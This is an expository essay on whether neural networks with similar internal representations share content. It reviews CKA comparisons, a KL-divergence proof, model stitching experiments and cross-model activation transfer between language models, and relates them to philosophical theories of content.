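If a state's content depends on how a network uses it, two networks whose states share content should do similar things with those states. Networks with high similarity scores should therefore behave similarly, and a network should still work correctly when one of its states is replaced with the matching state from the other. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on image classifiers and fairly small language models.

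### Similar geometry, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded the activity at the last token of each problem, calculated CKA for all 91 pairs of models, and sorted the problems by how many models solved them.

The models' activations were more alike on problems that fewer models solved. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 and 0.584. CKA was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems attention spreads over the whole text instead of concentrating on particular words,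 which would make the models' activations more alike.

The effect of difficulty varied by subject. It reversed in mathematics (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones) and nearly vanished in common sense. The gap averaged only about 0.02 across the four subjects, compared with 0.067 for all problems together, so part of the overall gap may arise because the hard and easy groups contain different mixtures of subjects.

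Chance could explain much of these high scores, since unrelated random activity would give a CKA of about 0.91 with 201 inputs and 2,048 units. Real activity varies along fewer directions, which lowers that figure, but untrained models still had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* also found a higher CKA between untrained models, at about 0.8 for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 before training and about 0.01 after. Nearest-neighbour overlap in that paper was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the untrained ones, at about 0.05.

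Usama and Chang also split each model into two stages. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activity as input, to predict whether the model would solve a problem, and split the model at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems alike but reason about them differently. But late layers also prepare the next token, and models with different vocabularies may do that differently even if they reason alike. The paper gives an average of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

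When Usama and Chang applied one model's probe for predicting success to another model, it was right 66% of the time, little better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that every model solved, and 5.5% on a larger set. They infer that the models share this information without using it. But the probe may detect a signal that predicts right answers without helping to produce them, so the result doesn't show that the models ignore the concepts they share.

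Probes for ordinary topics can transfer better, at least between related models. In an informal test, a probe for whether a text was about sport was 97% accurate when moved from a small Llama model to a larger one. Between a Gemma and a Qwen model, a sport probe was only 71% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and a probe for positive or negative sentiment did no better than guessing.

### Similar answers, different geometry

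The opposite case is easier to establish, because there is a proof. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that choose an answer $y$ for an input $x$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation vector and $g(y)$ is a fixed vector for each possible answer. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors are varied enough, an earlier theorem guarantees that an invertible linear transformation turns one model's final vectors into the other's.

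Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This standard measure averages the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities for each answer, weighting each answer by the probability the first model gives it.

A small example shows how the proof works. Two networks each place four categories at the compass points. Clockwise from north, network A has cat, dog, truck and van, while network B has cat, truck, dog and van. Every input's vector has length 1 and points towards the correct category. The answer vectors point in the same four directions, and we can make them as long as we like.

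| Length of answer vectors | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence between A and B | Correlation of distances between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.03 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | −0.5 |

Longer answer vectors make both networks more confident, so their outputs become almost identical, but the positions of the inputs do not change. Given a cat, A gives "dog" a higher probability than "truck" and B gives it a lower one, but both probabilities are so small that the difference barely affects KL divergence. No linear transformation turns one network's arrangement into the other's. In the paper's simulation, KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average CCA correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

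Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance, based on how much the differences between the models' log-probabilities vary across inputs and answers. Unlikely answers count fully in this distance. For a cat, the log-probability of "dog" minus that of "truck" is 10 in the last version of network A and −10 in the last version of B. If the stricter distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of entries in $f(x)$. This bound is so loose that when $f(x)$ has 4,096 entries, it is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012.

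They also found that trained networks can arrange the same categories differently. They repeatedly trained a classifier whose final vectors had only two numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average CCA correlation between them was only 0.55.

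The two networks performed equally well with different geometry, but their outputs were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten categories, so some related categories may end up apart. On artificial data, wider networks became more alike in both their outputs and their geometry.

Shea can still assign networks A and B the same contents, and Churchland still can't. The stricter distance supports Churchland's view, because it shows that the difference in geometry appears in behaviour, where the networks differ in which mistake they are closer to making. Whether they use their states in the same way therefore depends on whether use includes how close each network is to making a particular mistake.

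### Joining two networks

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether the internal states of two networks do the same job. Stitching tests this directly by making one network work with the other's states. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a version in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool for comparing networks. It works as follows:

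1. Keep the layers of network A up to some point, and the layers of network B after some point.
2. Join them with a small trainable layer, the stitch, which is usually linear.
3. Train only the stitch, leaving both networks' weights as they are.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network with that of B.

If the accuracy hardly drops, B can use A's states once the stitch has translated them. The stitch has to be simple, or it could learn the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects this test to similarity scores by showing that kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, can bound the error after stitching. It also suggests stitching from an untrained network to see how much the stitch learns by itself.

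Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a stitch between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when it joined a late layer of the first network to a much earlier layer of the second. They suspected that stitches were producing states that the second network doesn't normally have but that happened to give similar results.

### How a stitch can join unrelated networks

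Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed how serious this problem is in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise plain squares of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They joined the colour network to the digit network and trained the stitch on the coloured squares, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network was right 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task, although the combined network had never received a picture of a digit.

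The same thing happened with harder tasks. A network for photographs, joined at the last layer to a network for birdsong, sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88.4% accuracy, while the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong was only 78%. Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers. When they stitched these clusters into the later layers of a network for photographs, accuracy again reached 100%.

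Smith and colleagues think the stitches worked because the states formed well-separated clusters. If the centres of ten clusters point in independent directions, a linear map can send each centre to any chosen point. It can send the cluster for red to where the digit network represents zeros, and the digit network then outputs "zero". When they added noise that blurred the clusters, accuracy fell.

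Some pairs could not be joined. Stitching a network trained on pictures with altered textures into one trained on ordinary photographs gave at most 49% accuracy, while the second network scores 76% by itself. Such a failure is hard to interpret, because a better stitch might exist. If the stitch was trained on the right answers, success may not show that the two networks represent the same things either, because the first network may only need to separate the categories.

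### A stricter way to fit the stitch

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* addresses the problem by changing the pictures used to train the stitch. For each original picture, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until it produces nearly the same activity in the first network. They then train the combined network to give the same answers as the second network does on these new pictures. Finally, they test it on ordinary pictures.

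Suppose the first network recognises cats only by a red pixel, so a picture altered into noise with a red pixel puts it in the same state as a picture of a cat. The second network relies on shape and might classify the noise as a frog. The stitch then learns to map the first network's state for a red pixel to the second network's state for a frog, so the combined network fails on cats. If both networks had relied on shape, the altered picture would have kept the relevant shapes, and the second network would still have classified it as a cat.

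Ordinary stitching made a network trained to rely on coloured pixels appear very similar to a normal network in the deep layers. Their similarity fell to chance with the altered pictures, while two normal networks trained from different random starts remained more alike. The method doesn't work if the stitch is trained on the correct labels, because the labels don't depend on how the second network responds.

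Results also depend on whether the stitch is trained to reproduce the second network's answers or its activity at the join. Matching activity is the stricter target, and can be too strict, because it penalises differences that later layers ignore. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check the results against.

### Moving activity between language models

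Experiments with language models usually insert a translated activation vector into the second model while it runs. The August 2026 study *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer vectors for questions into another's. For three pairs of models, the translated vector was closest to the vector for the right question, out of 20, in 45% to 50% of cases. Chance was 5%, and an untrained translator scored 5% to 15%. Translation into FLAN-T5, which has a different design, did no better than chance.

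The study then gave the second model only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the model's own vector at the last token with the translated one, and let the model generate up to 25 tokens. It tested whether the model's activity for the generated text was closest to its activity for the original question. As a control, the study inserted the vector for a different question.

| Models | Right question found from the vector | Match after inserting the right vector | Match after inserting a wrong vector |
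|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |

The vectors for Mistral-7B were as easy to identify as those for Phi-3-mini but had no detectable effect. The one positive result was 7 successes in 30 trials, with three runs on each of ten questions. The study reports a corrected $p$-value of 0.047, but that probably overstates the evidence, because repeated runs of one question aren't independent.

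Even in the successful cases, Phi-3-mini seldom answered the question. When it received the vector for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle, and when the question was how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The study concludes that a representational vehicle moved between the models and makes no claim about its content. This caution is reasonable, but counting legs is similar enough to counting wheels to suggest that some coarse content may have moved too.

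*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) reports a larger failure. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations to Pythia-410M's, and the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. Both models read 396 questions that required combining several facts.

| What the larger model received | Answers containing the right phrase |
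|---|---|
| Nothing inserted | 8.8% |
| Its own activity, reinserted | 8.8% |
| A little translated activity added to its own | 9.3% |
| Translated activity in place of its own, at the right scale | 0.8% |
| Translated activity from other questions | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0% |

Reinserting the model's own activity did no harm, so the insertion procedure did not cause the collapse after replacement. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the correct one still has a component at right angles to it that is about a quarter of the vector's length, and later layers may be sensitive to that error. The collapse is more informative than the slight gain from adding activity, which was within the range of chance. Even a perfect translation might not have helped when added, because the larger model had already processed the question and the smaller model's activity may have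 contained no useful extra information.

A transferred vector can also improve a model's answers merely by pushing the model towards a particular answer, whatever the question. *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replacing the vector with one of equal length from a different story with the same correct answer. If the two vectors work equally well, the improvement doesn't depend on the particular story.

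The experiment tested two groups of three models, one with models from different families and one with related Qwen models. On stories about whether an action follows a social norm, the mixed group got 93.5% right with the vector from the current story inserted, 84.9% with a substitute vector and 85.9% with nothing inserted. The current story's vector clearly carried information specific to that story. In the Qwen group, a general push towards the right answer had a large effect, but the current story's vector did no better than the substitute.

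On a second task, choosing the right ending for a story, the current vector slightly raised the Qwen group's confidence but not its accuracy. The mixed group's gain in confidence was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers used the correct answer to set the direction of every vector, including the substitutes. The comparison between vectors is therefore fair, but it doesn't show that one model could learn the answer from another in this way.

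### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

Two networks can reach the same answers by different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks share a method without having to describe it. They start from the principle that two descriptions of a mechanism are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

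The test first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether two variants of one network are more alike than a variant of each. If the networks share a mechanism, this should happen about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two checks each, and $s$ checks in which the variants of one network were more alike, the score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

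The score is 1 if the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, and 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike.

To check the test against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. For each program, they built 100 transformers that carried it out with at least 96% accuracy. The sorting programs scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting programs. Unlike this test, a raw CKA score doesn't include a comparison with other ways of doing the same task.

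They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different internal components. The average score between the families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in one family also share a design and training data, which could raise the scores within a family whatever mechanism they use.

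To use the test, researchers need to know in advance which parts of a network matter for the task. Sun and Toneva also prove that differences between representations limit how much two mechanisms can differ, but the limit is loose if the descriptions are vague, such as "gives the right answer", which fits many very different networks. Networks can also share a mechanism without sharing content, just as the same sorting program could order either prices or temperatures.

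### What a transfer adds, and what it leaves open

A successful transfer that passes the right controls is stronger evidence of shared content than a high similarity score. It shows that the second network's later layers respond to the translated state much as they respond to the network's own states. Unlike a high score alone, this partly meets Shea's requirement that the network use the resemblance.

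But even a perfect transfer doesn't show that two states refer to the same thing. In the example of two worlds with red and green swapped, a researcher could move the first network's state for a tomato into the second without any translation. The second network would correctly answer "red", although on views that tie content to the world, the state would now mean green.

The stitch also depends on which inputs the researcher pairs. If each network receives scenes from its own world, the best stitch leaves every state unchanged. If both receive the same photographs, the stitch must swap the states for red and green. Both stitches could work perfectly, so we can't tell from a successful transfer which one preserves reference.

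The same limit applies to models trained only on text, since a stitch between them would work equally well whichever colour "red" referred to.
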